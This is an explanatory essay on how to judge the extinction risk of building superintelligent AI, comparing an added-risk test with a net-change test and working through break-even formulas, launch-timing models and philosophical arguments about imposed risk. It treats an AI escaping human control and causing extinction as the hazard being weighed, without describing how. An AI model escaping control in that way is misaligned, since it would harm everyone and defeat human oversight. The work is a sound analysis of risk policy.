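# Net Change in Risk, Added Risk and the Choice of Baseline in Decisions about AI

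## What the two tests measure

Many researchers think that a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field, might escape human control and cause human extinction. If it worked as its makers intended, it might also protect people against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone deciding whether to build one has to decide how to count these two effects. The added-risk test measures only the probability of catastrophe that a project creates and gives no credit for other risks it removes. The net-change test measures whether the total probability of catastrophe ends up higher or lower than under a stated alternative, called the baseline, so a project can pass one test and fail the other on the same risk estimates.

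### Extinction risk over a period

A probability of extinction means little without a time period. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the thing to avoid is premature extinction. Over an unlimited future the probability is 100% on every path, so analysts choose a time horizon, often a century, and add up the risks within it. Safety regulators also specify a period, though a shorter one. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators state their limits per plant-year.

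The hazard rate is the probability per year that extinction happens, given that it has not happened yet. For a constant hazard rate μ, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, give the probability of extinction within *t* years as

1 − e^(−μt)

A hazard rate of about 0.0513% a year, or roughly 1 in 1,950, amounts to a 5% risk over a century. Multiplying the annual rate by 100 gives 5.13%, which is slightly too high because each year's hazard applies only if humanity has survived the previous years. The gap widens with time. Over a thousand years, the risk is 40%, but multiplication gives 51%.

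Hazard rates need not stay constant. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let the rate change as technology develops, and replace μt with the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time. They call that area cumulative risk. If it is infinite, the chance of long-run survival is zero, so survival requires, roughly, a world that keeps growing safer. Other writers use "cumulative" for the probability itself, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) does in defining total existential risk. Both tests work with the probability. (Existential risk is a wider term than extinction risk, since it also covers other losses as complete and permanent. The arithmetic is the same for either, provided the same event stands on both sides of the comparison.)

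Background risk is the probability of extinction from all causes other than advanced AI over the chosen horizon. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors use "background" more narrowly, for natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, excluding nuclear and biological weapons. A decision about AI requires the wider sense, because a capable system might reduce human-made dangers as well as natural ones. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) lists neglecting background risk as one of the three mistakes. Another is using cumulative risk when the risk in a particular period is what matters.

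Most background risk builds up with time. The longer humanity lives with large nuclear arsenals, the more likely someone is to use them. The EA Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* calls this a state risk, because it comes from remaining in a condition. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. A longer horizon therefore raises background risk but adds little or nothing to the risk of the AI transition, so the choice of horizon can change the verdict.

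### Absolute and marginal risk

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) distinguish two measures of how dangerous an AI system is. Absolute risk is the total risk. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the system and the risk under a baseline, the situation chosen for comparison. They note that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and provide little data for estimating absolute risk.

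A marginal risk is still best expressed in percentage points. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how the subtraction works in practice. Analysts first estimate the risk in a scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. They then estimate the risk with the models in use, and the difference is the marginal risk. The paper treats scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system as having no baseline of this kind, which makes sense because those scenarios could not occur without the AI system.

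The concept of marginal risk doesn't specify which baseline to use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. Two companies could therefore report different marginal risks for the same system without either making an error.

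### The tests stated exactly

Let *p* be the probability, over the chosen horizon, that a project causes human extinction. The strict form of the added-risk test forbids the project whenever *p* is above zero, so the only factual question is whether the project could cause extinction at all. The threshold form forbids the project when *p* exceeds a limit *L*, fixed in advance, so the result depends on how large *p* is and who chose *L*.

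Existing safety rules mostly take the threshold form, often with two limits. Koessler and colleagues report that, for British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between two such limits, regulators commonly require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A regulator may also set a higher limit for an activity with large benefits, so benefits can influence *L*. But once *L* is fixed, a project with *p* above it fails, however many other dangers it would remove.

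The net-change test compares R₁, the total probability of extinction if the project goes ahead, with R₀, the total probability under the baseline. The project passes if R₁ is no greater than R₀. A cautious decision-maker could require a reduction of at least one percentage point, for example, so the limit in this test is also a choice.

Both tests need a quantity to estimate and a limit to compare it with. Only the net-change test also needs R₀, which has no value until someone specifies which world it describes. But where AI worsens an existing danger, such as engineered pandemics, an estimator using the added-risk test has to subtract the existing danger to find *p*. That subtraction isolates the harm AI adds, and reductions in other dangers still do not offset it.

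### The total-risk formula

Suppose background risk is *b*, and a successful AI system would remove a share *f* of it. If the developer launches the system, extinction can come about in two ways. The AI causes it, with probability *p*. Or humanity survives the launch, with probability 1 − *p*, and then succumbs to the background risk that remains, which is *b*(1 − *f*). Adding the two gives the total risk with AI:

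R₁ = p + (1 − p) × b × (1 − f)

In an illustrative case, *b* is 5% over a century, *f* is 60% and *p* is 2%. These figures are not estimates of the real risks. Out of 10,000 worlds without AI, 500 end in extinction. With AI, the AI itself causes extinction in 200 worlds. Of the 9,800 that survive the launch, 2%, or another 196, end in extinction from the remaining background risk. The total is 396 in 10,000, or 3.96%.

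Total risk has fallen by 1.04 percentage points, from 5% to 3.96%, so the project passes the net-change test. It also carries a 2% chance of killing everyone, and the AI now accounts for just over half of the remaining risk. The project therefore fails the strict added-risk test, and it passes the threshold form only if *L* is at least 2%.

How dangerous could the AI be before total risk stopped falling? Setting R₁ equal to *b* and solving for *p* gives the break-even risk:

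p* = fb / (1 − b(1 − f))

In the example, break-even risk is 0.03 divided by 0.98, or about 3.1%. When *b* is small, the denominator is close to 1, so break-even risk is roughly *f* times *b*, the amount of background risk the AI would remove. Break-even risk reaches its maximum, *b*, only if the AI removes all background risk. If the AI removes none, any risk of its own raises the total. If it makes other dangers worse, so that *f* is negative, the project fails the net-change test even when *p* is zero.

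Break-even risk depends on the horizon because *b* does. The table holds the hazard rate at the level that gives 5% a century, *f* at 60% and *p* at 2%.

| Horizon | Background risk | Total risk with AI | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 2.53% | 2.99% | 1.53% |
| 100 years | 5.00% | 3.96% | 3.06% |
| 200 years | 9.75% | 5.82% | 6.09% |
| 1,000 years | 40.1% | 17.7% | 28.7% |

The AI is the same in every row, but the project raises total risk and fails over 50 years, while over a century it passes. The result changes at about 65 years.

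### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes a single launch. Bostrom makes the same simplification in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient with a fatal heart condition. He concedes that superintelligence may arrive through a continuous series of advances and deployments, but expects the problem to have the same structure in that case.

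A single launch also means a choice between now and never, with no option to wait for a safer system. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) adds that option. Each year of delay exposes humanity to another year of background hazard but makes the AI somewhat safer. The best time to launch is when the proportional yearly gain in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the background hazard rate. Suppose AI risk shrinks by 10% a year and the background hazard rate is 0.1% a year. With those figures, Binder's condition implies that waiting improves the odds until AI risk has fallen to about 1%. The same hazard rate produces a cumulative risk of 9.5% over a century, so in a now-or-never choice, an AI that removed all background risk would pass the net-change test at any risk up to 9.5%, even though launching later could be much better.

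The formula also assumes that the AI risk comes before every other danger. Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that the order matters, because a superintelligence might spare humanity the danger from a technology such as advanced nanotechnology, but only if it arrives first. If the launch in the example came 30 years into the century, humanity would already have faced about 1.5 percentage points of background risk, which the AI could not reduce. With the other figures unchanged, total risk would be 4.86%, and the benefit would shrink from 1.04 percentage points to 0.14.

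Finally, failure in the formula means extinction, which would leave nobody for the background risks to threaten, so *b*(1 − *f*) is multiplied by 1 − *p*. The formula does not cover a disaster that left survivors but made them poorer and more exposed to the next pandemic or war. The chance that an attempt to build the system might fail harmlessly is less of a problem. Binder notes that it makes the difference between trying and doing nothing smaller but does not change which is better.

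Comparing 3.96% with 5% also assumes that, without the project, nobody would launch such a system during the century, because background risk by definition excludes advanced AI. The derivation of break-even risk relies on the same assumption when it sets R₁ equal to *b*. If a competitor would launch an identical system in this developer's place, R₀ is also 3.96%, and the project's net change is zero.

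## The added-risk test

A developer whose system kills everyone has killed them, even if a competitor would otherwise have launched the same system. Under the added-risk test, this is what matters. The argument for the test comes from moral philosophy and has three premises. The first is that people have a moral claim not to be exposed by others to a risk of death without their consent or an adequate justification. The second is that whoever creates a risk is responsible for it. The third is that a benefit elsewhere does not by itself cancel the claim.

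### The claim against imposed risk

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from the right not to have one's health or property put at risk by other people's actions. He treats this as a prima facie moral right, which holds unless something overrides it. People can have this claim even when no harm results. In a case that the philosopher Bowen calls Roulette, a shooter gambles with someone's life, but she is unharmed. Bowen argues that if she found out, she would feel wronged, as well as thinking that the shooter had acted wrongly. This suggests that she had a right not to be put at risk. By the same reasoning, a company that launched an AI system with a 2% chance of killing everyone would wrong people even if no one was harmed.

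The premise about responsibility conflicts with standard risk analysis, which multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity, regardless of whether the danger comes from a storm or a factory. Hansson objects that people take, run or impose risks, and that it makes a moral difference whether someone risks their own life or another person's in the hope of earning a fortune. The entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares throwing a brick at someone from a high building with throwing it down without checking whether anyone is below. Probabilities alone do not obviously capture the difference. A developer has to answer for its AI in a way that nobody has to answer for an asteroid. Many consequentialists reject this premise because they think that failing to prevent a death is as bad as causing one, and so see no reason to count the developer's risk separately.

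Hansson uses the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory to show why a benefit elsewhere may not be enough. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would then have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 expected deaths, compared with ten from releasing the gas. Hansson argues that a rational manager may still refuse to send him, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights.

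T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, gives this premise a more general basis. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that, on this view, an action is right only if it is permitted by a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Under the theory, many people's small complaints cannot together outweigh one person's large complaint, so saving one woman from a terminal illness comes before sparing any number of people a mild headache.

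### The collider debate

Physicists have had to decide how small an added risk of extinction must be to be acceptable. Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their analysis ruled this out fairly definitively. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Compton said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could find no calculation that would produce such a figure, and the physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made it up.

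Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, was writing about a newer machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a negatively charged lump of exotic matter that would keep fusing with ordinary nuclei until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had convincing theoretical reasons to think this was impossible. Two groups, Busza and colleagues and Dar and colleagues, also argued from observation. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. If such collisions made killer strangelets, the Moon would probably not have survived for 4.5 billion years, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do.

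Dar's group used the supernova rate to calculate that the risk over RHIC's ten-year run was below 2 in 100 million. They concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this was wrong because the same bound, applied over 500 million years, is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth. Busza's group first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they withdrew this description and declined to decide what risk was acceptable. As Kent understood it, the US government had by then authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original paper.

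Kent stressed that these figures were upper bounds and that the true risk might well be zero. But anyone who relies on a bound alone has to ask whether they would go ahead if the true risk were that high. With a world population of six billion, a risk of 2 in 100 million means 120 expected deaths, and the most conservative of Busza's revised bounds means 60,000. Kent thought RHIC would clearly never have won approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and he argued that a gamble with the same expected deaths is at least as bad, since societies are normally averse to risk. The leader of the panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called multiplying the risk by the population "absurd".

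Kent derived a limit on acceptable risk from British rules for disposing of solid nuclear waste. Operators had to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed until it fell below one in a million per year. The accidents covered would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent assumed about five. Killing everyone is roughly a billion times worse. A consistent limit would therefore be a billion times lower, at 10⁻¹⁵ (one in a million billion) per year, and an acceptable risk would have to be well below that.

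This figure excludes future generations. To include them, Kent supposed that the Earth could hold ten billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the present population, and lowers the limit to 10⁻²² per year. He acknowledged that this step was controversial.

Kent adds up expected deaths, which the contractualists refuse to do, and still reaches a very strict limit. But the collider debate is little help in deciding whether a project should get credit for reducing other dangers. Nobody built RHIC to prevent extinction, so any risk it posed would also have raised the total, and the net-change test would have counted against it too. Kent did concede that research might lead to a discovery that saved many lives, and that in principle this gives "something to offset" against the chance of catastrophe. He argued that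 such a benefit might justify the risk but could not make it negligible.

Kent was less willing to justify new dangers by comparing them with natural ones. Under what physicists called the asteroid test, an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from large asteroids, which Kent put at about one in a billion per year. He asked readers to imagine an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent and defended itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. He also noted that people could learn to deflect asteroids. Still, he admitted that many thoughtful people found some version of the test reasonable.

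### Russell's ceiling for AI

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, proposed a limit for extinction risk from AI on 2 December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that the risk humanity would accept as reasonable was "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He said people needed to be confident that the risk was no worse than the background risk from "asteroids and so on".

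In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell derived the limit differently. If one nuclear meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, Russell argued, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. That makes extinction only 10 to 100 times worse than a meltdown. If Russell had scaled the limit by deaths, as Kent did, and assumed that a meltdown kills 1,000 people, the ceiling would have been about 1 in 80 trillion per year. Russell's figure of one in 100 million is also ten times higher than the asteroid test would allow. The asteroid comparison uses a background risk only to set the limit. An AI system that protected the Earth from asteroids would get no credit for it, so Russell's ceiling belongs to the added-risk test.

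Current estimates of AI risk are so high that the choice between these ceilings hardly matters. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Spread evenly over the decade, that is about 1% a year, a million times Russell's ceiling. Russell said in the interview that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which would fit a risk of about 0.1% a year.

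Estimates of this kind are mostly personal judgements, and Russell testified that it was very difficult to put a reliable percentage on the risk. That uncertainty counts against the developer if the developer bears the burden of proof. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), companies in high-risk industries with mature safety practices bear that burden and have to show that their activities keep risk below an acceptable level. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, contrasts AI with the atomic bomb. The bomb's designers calculated that a runaway reaction was extraordinarily unlikely before they went ahead in 1945, whereas leading AI scientists do not say that anyone has found the risk of extinction negligible.

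Could a developer meet such a ceiling? *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models safety knowledge as a quantity *S* that multiplies a system's hazard by e^(−S). To bring an unprotected hazard *h* below a ceiling *c*, researchers need

S ≥ ln(h/c)

Halving the hazard takes about 0.69 units of knowledge. Cutting it by a factor of a million takes 13.8, twenty times as much. If the deadline is fixed and researchers cannot produce the knowledge in time, slowing development or reordering the research does not help. Unless they know a minimum rate of progress in safety research, they cannot guarantee any fixed ceiling below the unprotected hazard. A government that adopted Russell's ceiling would therefore have to be willing to give up its deadlines.

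### The paralysis objection

If people have a right against any added risk of death, almost everything is forbidden. Someone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident will die. Hansson, who defends a right against imposed risk, says that enforcing it without exceptions would make human society impossible. Requiring everyone's actual consent would not help, because each resident could veto every driver, and the drivers could veto the residents' coal fires, since the smoke harms their health.

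Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, raises the objection against contractualism as well. She argues that many of its principles amount to adding up harms and benefits under another name. The rest, she says, work only in a few odd cases and would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct.

A test that covered only extinction would not restrict driving, since no car journey threatens humanity. Kent responded similarly to the charge that his limits would halt progress. He said it is too early to worry until someone identifies specific activities that a strict policy would wrongly stop. But a zero limit would stop some activities that protect humanity, such as research on dangerous viruses that might produce a vaccine or start a pandemic.

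Protective measures are a harder problem for the added-risk test than driving is. Suppose a disease will kill 1 in 100 children and a vaccine against it will kill 1 in 100,000. Among a million children, vaccination causes ten deaths and prevents about 10,000. The vaccine fails the strict test, and it also fails a version that allows an added risk of up to one in a million. Or suppose an asteroid is about to destroy all life, and a mission to deflect it has a 1% chance of dropping a fragment on a city. The mission also fails, although everyone in that city would die without it.

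### Thresholds, personal benefit and fair exchange

The obvious repair is to set a threshold probability below which the right does not apply. Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher who raised the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), doubted that a theory of rights could supply one. In the tradition he had in mind, stealing even a pin violates someone's rights. If there is no minimum size for a harm that is certain, there is no obvious basis for a minimum probability for a serious one. Hansson replies that a theory need not treat a small chance of a large harm like a small harm, but agrees that the limit would have to come from outside the theory of rights. In *Rights and Risk*, McKerlie (1986) thinks that Nozick's argument can be answered but that rights theories still cannot handle risk satisfactorily. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Smith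 (2024) suggests that probability is only one measure of risk, and that another is how abnormal events would have to be for harm to follow.

Kent and Russell took their proposed limits from nuclear regulation and asteroid statistics. A threshold of this kind brings back net comparison only if regulators set it by weighing benefits. It permits driving but still forbids the vaccine and the asteroid mission if their risks exceed it. Giving each project its own limit is also unsafe, because a hundred independent projects that each carried a 1% risk of extinction would together carry a risk of 63%.

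The added-risk test permits the vaccine if it makes an exception for people who themselves gain. In Johann Frick's version of contractualism, which Rüger sets out, whether a policy is justified depends on each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. In one of Frick's examples, a virus will kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one leg of each child. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 on a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0, the risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. Frick would choose it, although about 1,000 children will die, because it is the better choice for every child at the time. Under another form of contractualism, the policy to choose is the one that minimises the worst complaint anyone will have afterwards,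 which here is the paralysing vaccine.

Frick's approach brings back net comparison but applies it to each person separately, so a fall in total risk isn't enough to permit a project. In the example from the previous section, total risk fell over a century but rose over any period shorter than about 65 years. The risk to a person with 40 years left would rise from 2.0% to 2.8%, while the risk to a newborn with 80 years left would fall from 4.0% to 3.6%. Most adults alive at the launch could therefore object that the project made them less safe, and the case for it would depend on other benefits to them or on the claims of younger and future people.

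Rüger objects that Frick's approach makes too much depend on ignorance. In one example, a villain holds 26 hostages in boxes and offers a choice between killing the one in the weakest box and injuring the other 25, lowering each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see who is in the weakest box, contractualism protects that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected well-being of 9.62 if the villain kills one person and 9.52 if he injures 25. Frick's view then favours the killing, and Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should matter.

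Hansson's answer to paralysis is a fair exchange of risks. Allowing a risk only if it benefits the exposed person more than it endangers them would still stop traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's journey. But people can gain from a general permission to drive, even though each driver endangers the others. They can also exchange different kinds of risk, as when two people each live near a factory that makes goods for the other. Hansson's final proposal is that nobody may expose a person to a risk unless it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. He requires the system to be equitable because a rule that required only an advantage for each person would allow a protected upper class to leave dangerous work to people who were only marginally better off than they would be outside society.

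This proposal also requires a net comparison and a baseline, since "advantage" means doing better than one would without the system. Unlike the net-change test, it requires that each person gain and that the gains be shared fairly. A lower risk of extinction protects everyone alive at the time, but the wealth from advanced AI could go mostly to its owners, while everyone else bore the same risk of death as the owners. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* criticises Frick's approach for failing to explain why society owes compensation to the victims of risks it permits. After an extinction, nobody would be left to compensate, so people would have to receive any compensation before the launch.

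## The net-change test

The asteroid mission that failed the added-risk test passes the net-change test easily, because it removes far more risk than it adds. A defence of advanced AI can take the same form:

1. Every course open to humanity carries some risk of extinction, including never building advanced AI.
2. What matters in choosing between courses is the total risk of extinction, whatever causes it.
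3. Advanced AI would remove more extinction risk than it would add.
4. So humanity is right to develop it.

Few people deny that humanity would face some risk without AI, but people disagree about how much. Hansson and the contractualists would reject the claim that only total risk matters. Whether AI would remove more risk than it adds is a factual question.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them. They imply that a world with advanced AI would be safer than one that never has it. But a world where people waited ten years and then built a better-tested system might be safer still.

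### Surgery and Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends the first premise in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, writing that "the baseline is not safe". He rejects the comparison, made by Stuart Russell and others, between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and compares it to risky surgery instead. A healthy person who plays roulette takes on a risk of death, and surviving the game does not make them any safer. A patient with severe heart disease may die during bypass surgery, but without the operation the disease will probably kill them within months. In the total-risk formula, the patient has a large background risk to remove, while the roulette player has none.

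Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die. Yudkowsky and Soares use "everyone dies" to mean that everyone would die at once and leave no descendants, whereas in Bostrom's reply people die one after another, as they always have, and their children and grandchildren live on.

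His first model uses the second meaning. It offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a probability of failure *x*, launching raises life expectancy when

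(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The result depends less on the 1,400-year figure than it may seem. If success added only 20 years to the average life, launching would still raise life expectancy at any risk below 33%. If those longer lives were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 67%.

None of this calculates net extinction risk. If humanity faced no background risk of extinction, break-even risk would be zero, but Bostrom's limit would still be 97%, because people would still grow old and die. In the example from the first section, launching at a 97% risk would raise the total risk over a century from the background level of 5% to just over 97%.

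Bostrom is open about taking a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. In a note at the top of the version he posted online, he says he had also planned to work out the best timing for minimising existential risk, but left it for future work that "might never get done".

### Killing 97% to benefit 3%

One of the objections that readers posted under the online version starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. In the model, a launch with a 97% risk of extinction then has the same value as one that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The commenter thought that almost everyone would find the second launch morally reprehensible. For anyone who cares even slightly about future people, the launch that risks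 extinction is worse, because the 3% who survive the other one could have descendants.

Bostrom answered that the model was meant to show only that life expectancy rises under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out how the gains are distributed and the possibility that people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth, though his later models include some of these factors. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected outcomes are identical.

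That last point fits poorly with the net-change test, because the test doesn't distinguish between killing people and letting a risk continue. The distinction comes from the kind of ethics that supports the added-risk test. It also gives more support to a government that merely fails to stop AI development than to the company that launches the system.

The commenter replied that the objection applies to the later models too. If AI risk starts at 50% and safety work reduces it by 5% a year, the optimal launch time in Bostrom's basic timing model is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. Life expectancy at that point is 774 years, but the commenter considers launching then equivalent to killing about a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

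Other critics said that even existing people want more than long and pleasant lives. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, commented on Bostrom's paper that people want their children to be happy and do not want the world to end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on remote chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out as a result. Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought that it could form part of a more plausible one. Another commenter defended the person-affecting view's relevance by arguing that birth rates are falling, that most politics concerns people now alive, and that participants in a study by Schubert and colleagues did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked the question in its plainest form.

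The surgery comparison also leaves out who decides. A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, but most people would have no say in the launch of a superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a complete ban, but he thinks a developer should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

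A commenter reran Bostrom's basic timing model for people who give some weight to future generations and would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the launch safer. If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people would wait eight months and have a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The less selfish group would wait 11 years and have a life expectancy of 1,008 years. On those assumptions, the longer wait reduces the risk of extinction from about 19% to about 6%.

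### What growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a related trade-off, in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. How long people should use it depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to them. If each doubling of income is always worth the same, a common assumption known as log utility, they should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If income loses its value faster, at a rate that economists also consider realistic, they should stop after four and a half years, with a cumulative risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they should not start in either case.

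In a second model, the extinction risk comes all at once. With the faster loss of value, 10% growth justifies a risk of up to 4.9%, and even infinite wealth justifies only 7.1%. But if AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", whereas a rich person gains little from becoming richer.

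Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk in this model. Without the improvement in mortality, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, since extinction would destroy more of what people value. If mortality improves and wealth also becomes infinite, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. The model holds birth rates constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever, which makes success enormously valuable.

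Like Bostrom's first model, Jones's calculation does not test net extinction risk, because it includes no explicit risk of extinction without AI. Every gamble that passes it therefore raises the total risk of extinction. Jones notes that the calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would disagree.

### An early estimate of the net effect

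Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked whether faster progress towards advanced AI would raise or lower the total risk of human extinction. He used a survey from a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The median estimate was a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, of which 5 percentage points came from advanced AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, and assumed that a safe AI would make the remaining risk negligible.

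On these assumptions, humanity faces about 0.16 percentage points of non-AI risk a year. Getting a safe AI one year earlier removes that much risk, so speeding up is worthwhile unless losing a year of preparation raises AI risk by more than 0.16 points, or about 3.3% of its initial level. For a five-year speed-up, the limit is about 16%.

Beckstead gave an example in which 20 more years of safety research would halve AI risk, from 5% to 2.5%. Each year of research would then reduce the risk by an average of 0.125 percentage points. That is less than 0.16, so going faster makes humanity safer on balance. But this result depends on each year of research reducing AI risk by the same number of points. If each year reduces it by the same proportion instead, losing the first year adds about 0.18 points, and going faster makes humanity less safe.

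The result also depends on how large AI risk is compared with all other extinction risks combined. If the two are equal, a speed-up of one year is worthwhile only if it raises AI risk by less than 1.2% of its size. If AI risk is ten times as large, the limit is 0.12%. Beckstead had little confidence in the survey, whose participants were probably more worried than most people, and he warned that other dangers might not be spread evenly over the century. A dangerous technology that would arrive after advanced AI with or without a speed-up gives no reason for one. Open Philanthropy concluded that the net effect of faster progress was unclear.

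### The best time to launch

Binder's 2021 timing model includes how AI risk would change with the launch date, which Beckstead did not model. It counts only extinction, and its objective is to maximise the chance that humanity survives until the launch and that the launch succeeds. In the model, a successful AI ends all extinction risk and a failed one kills everyone.

Let *h* be the background hazard rate and *p₀* the AI risk if the launch took place today. Suppose that safety work reduces AI risk at a steady rate *r*, so that after *t* years it is

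P = p₀ × e^(−rt)

The chance that humanity survives the first *t* years is e^(−ht), and the chance that the launch then succeeds is 1 − P. The overall chance of success is therefore

W = e^(−ht) × (1 − P)

A short delay has two effects. It reduces AI risk at a rate of *rP* a year. It also exposes humanity to the background hazard *h*, but this changes the outcome only where the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is *h*(1 − *P*) a year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is greater than the cost. The best moment to launch comes when they are equal:

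rP = h(1 − P), which gives P = h / (h + r)

The time it takes to reach that level is

t = (1/r) × ln(p₀(h + r)/h)

If AI risk is already at or below h/(h + r), waiting only makes things worse.

If AI risk starts at 20% and *r* is 10% a year, then with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, AI risk takes 30 years to fall to the acceptable level of 1% given in the first section. With a hazard of 1% a year, the acceptable level is about 9%, which AI risk reaches in just under eight years. A tenfold increase in the hazard therefore raises the acceptable AI risk about ninefold and shortens the wait by 22 years.

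Bostrom's basic timing model has almost the same form. In his appendix, Bostrom replaces the extinction hazard with ordinary mortality, *m₀*, which is 2.5% a year for people with 40 years left, and he allows for a small mortality rate *m₁* after success. The best level of AI risk at launch is then

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

For an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, this gives the eight-month wait mentioned earlier. Binder's formula gives a wait of about 30 years for nearly identical figures and an extinction hazard of 0.1%. Most of the urgency in Bostrom's result therefore comes from ageing and disease, which kill individuals but do not threaten humanity's survival.

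The same difference can put decision-makers in conflict with everyone else. Binder noted that most decision-makers probably care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that fears a nuclear attack might estimate the risk to its own survival at 1% a year and launch an AI once the AI risk falls to 9%, when it would be better for humanity to wait until that risk was 1%. A new safety technique could then make extinction more likely by lowering AI risk enough for the government to launch, but not enough for launching to be in humanity's interest.

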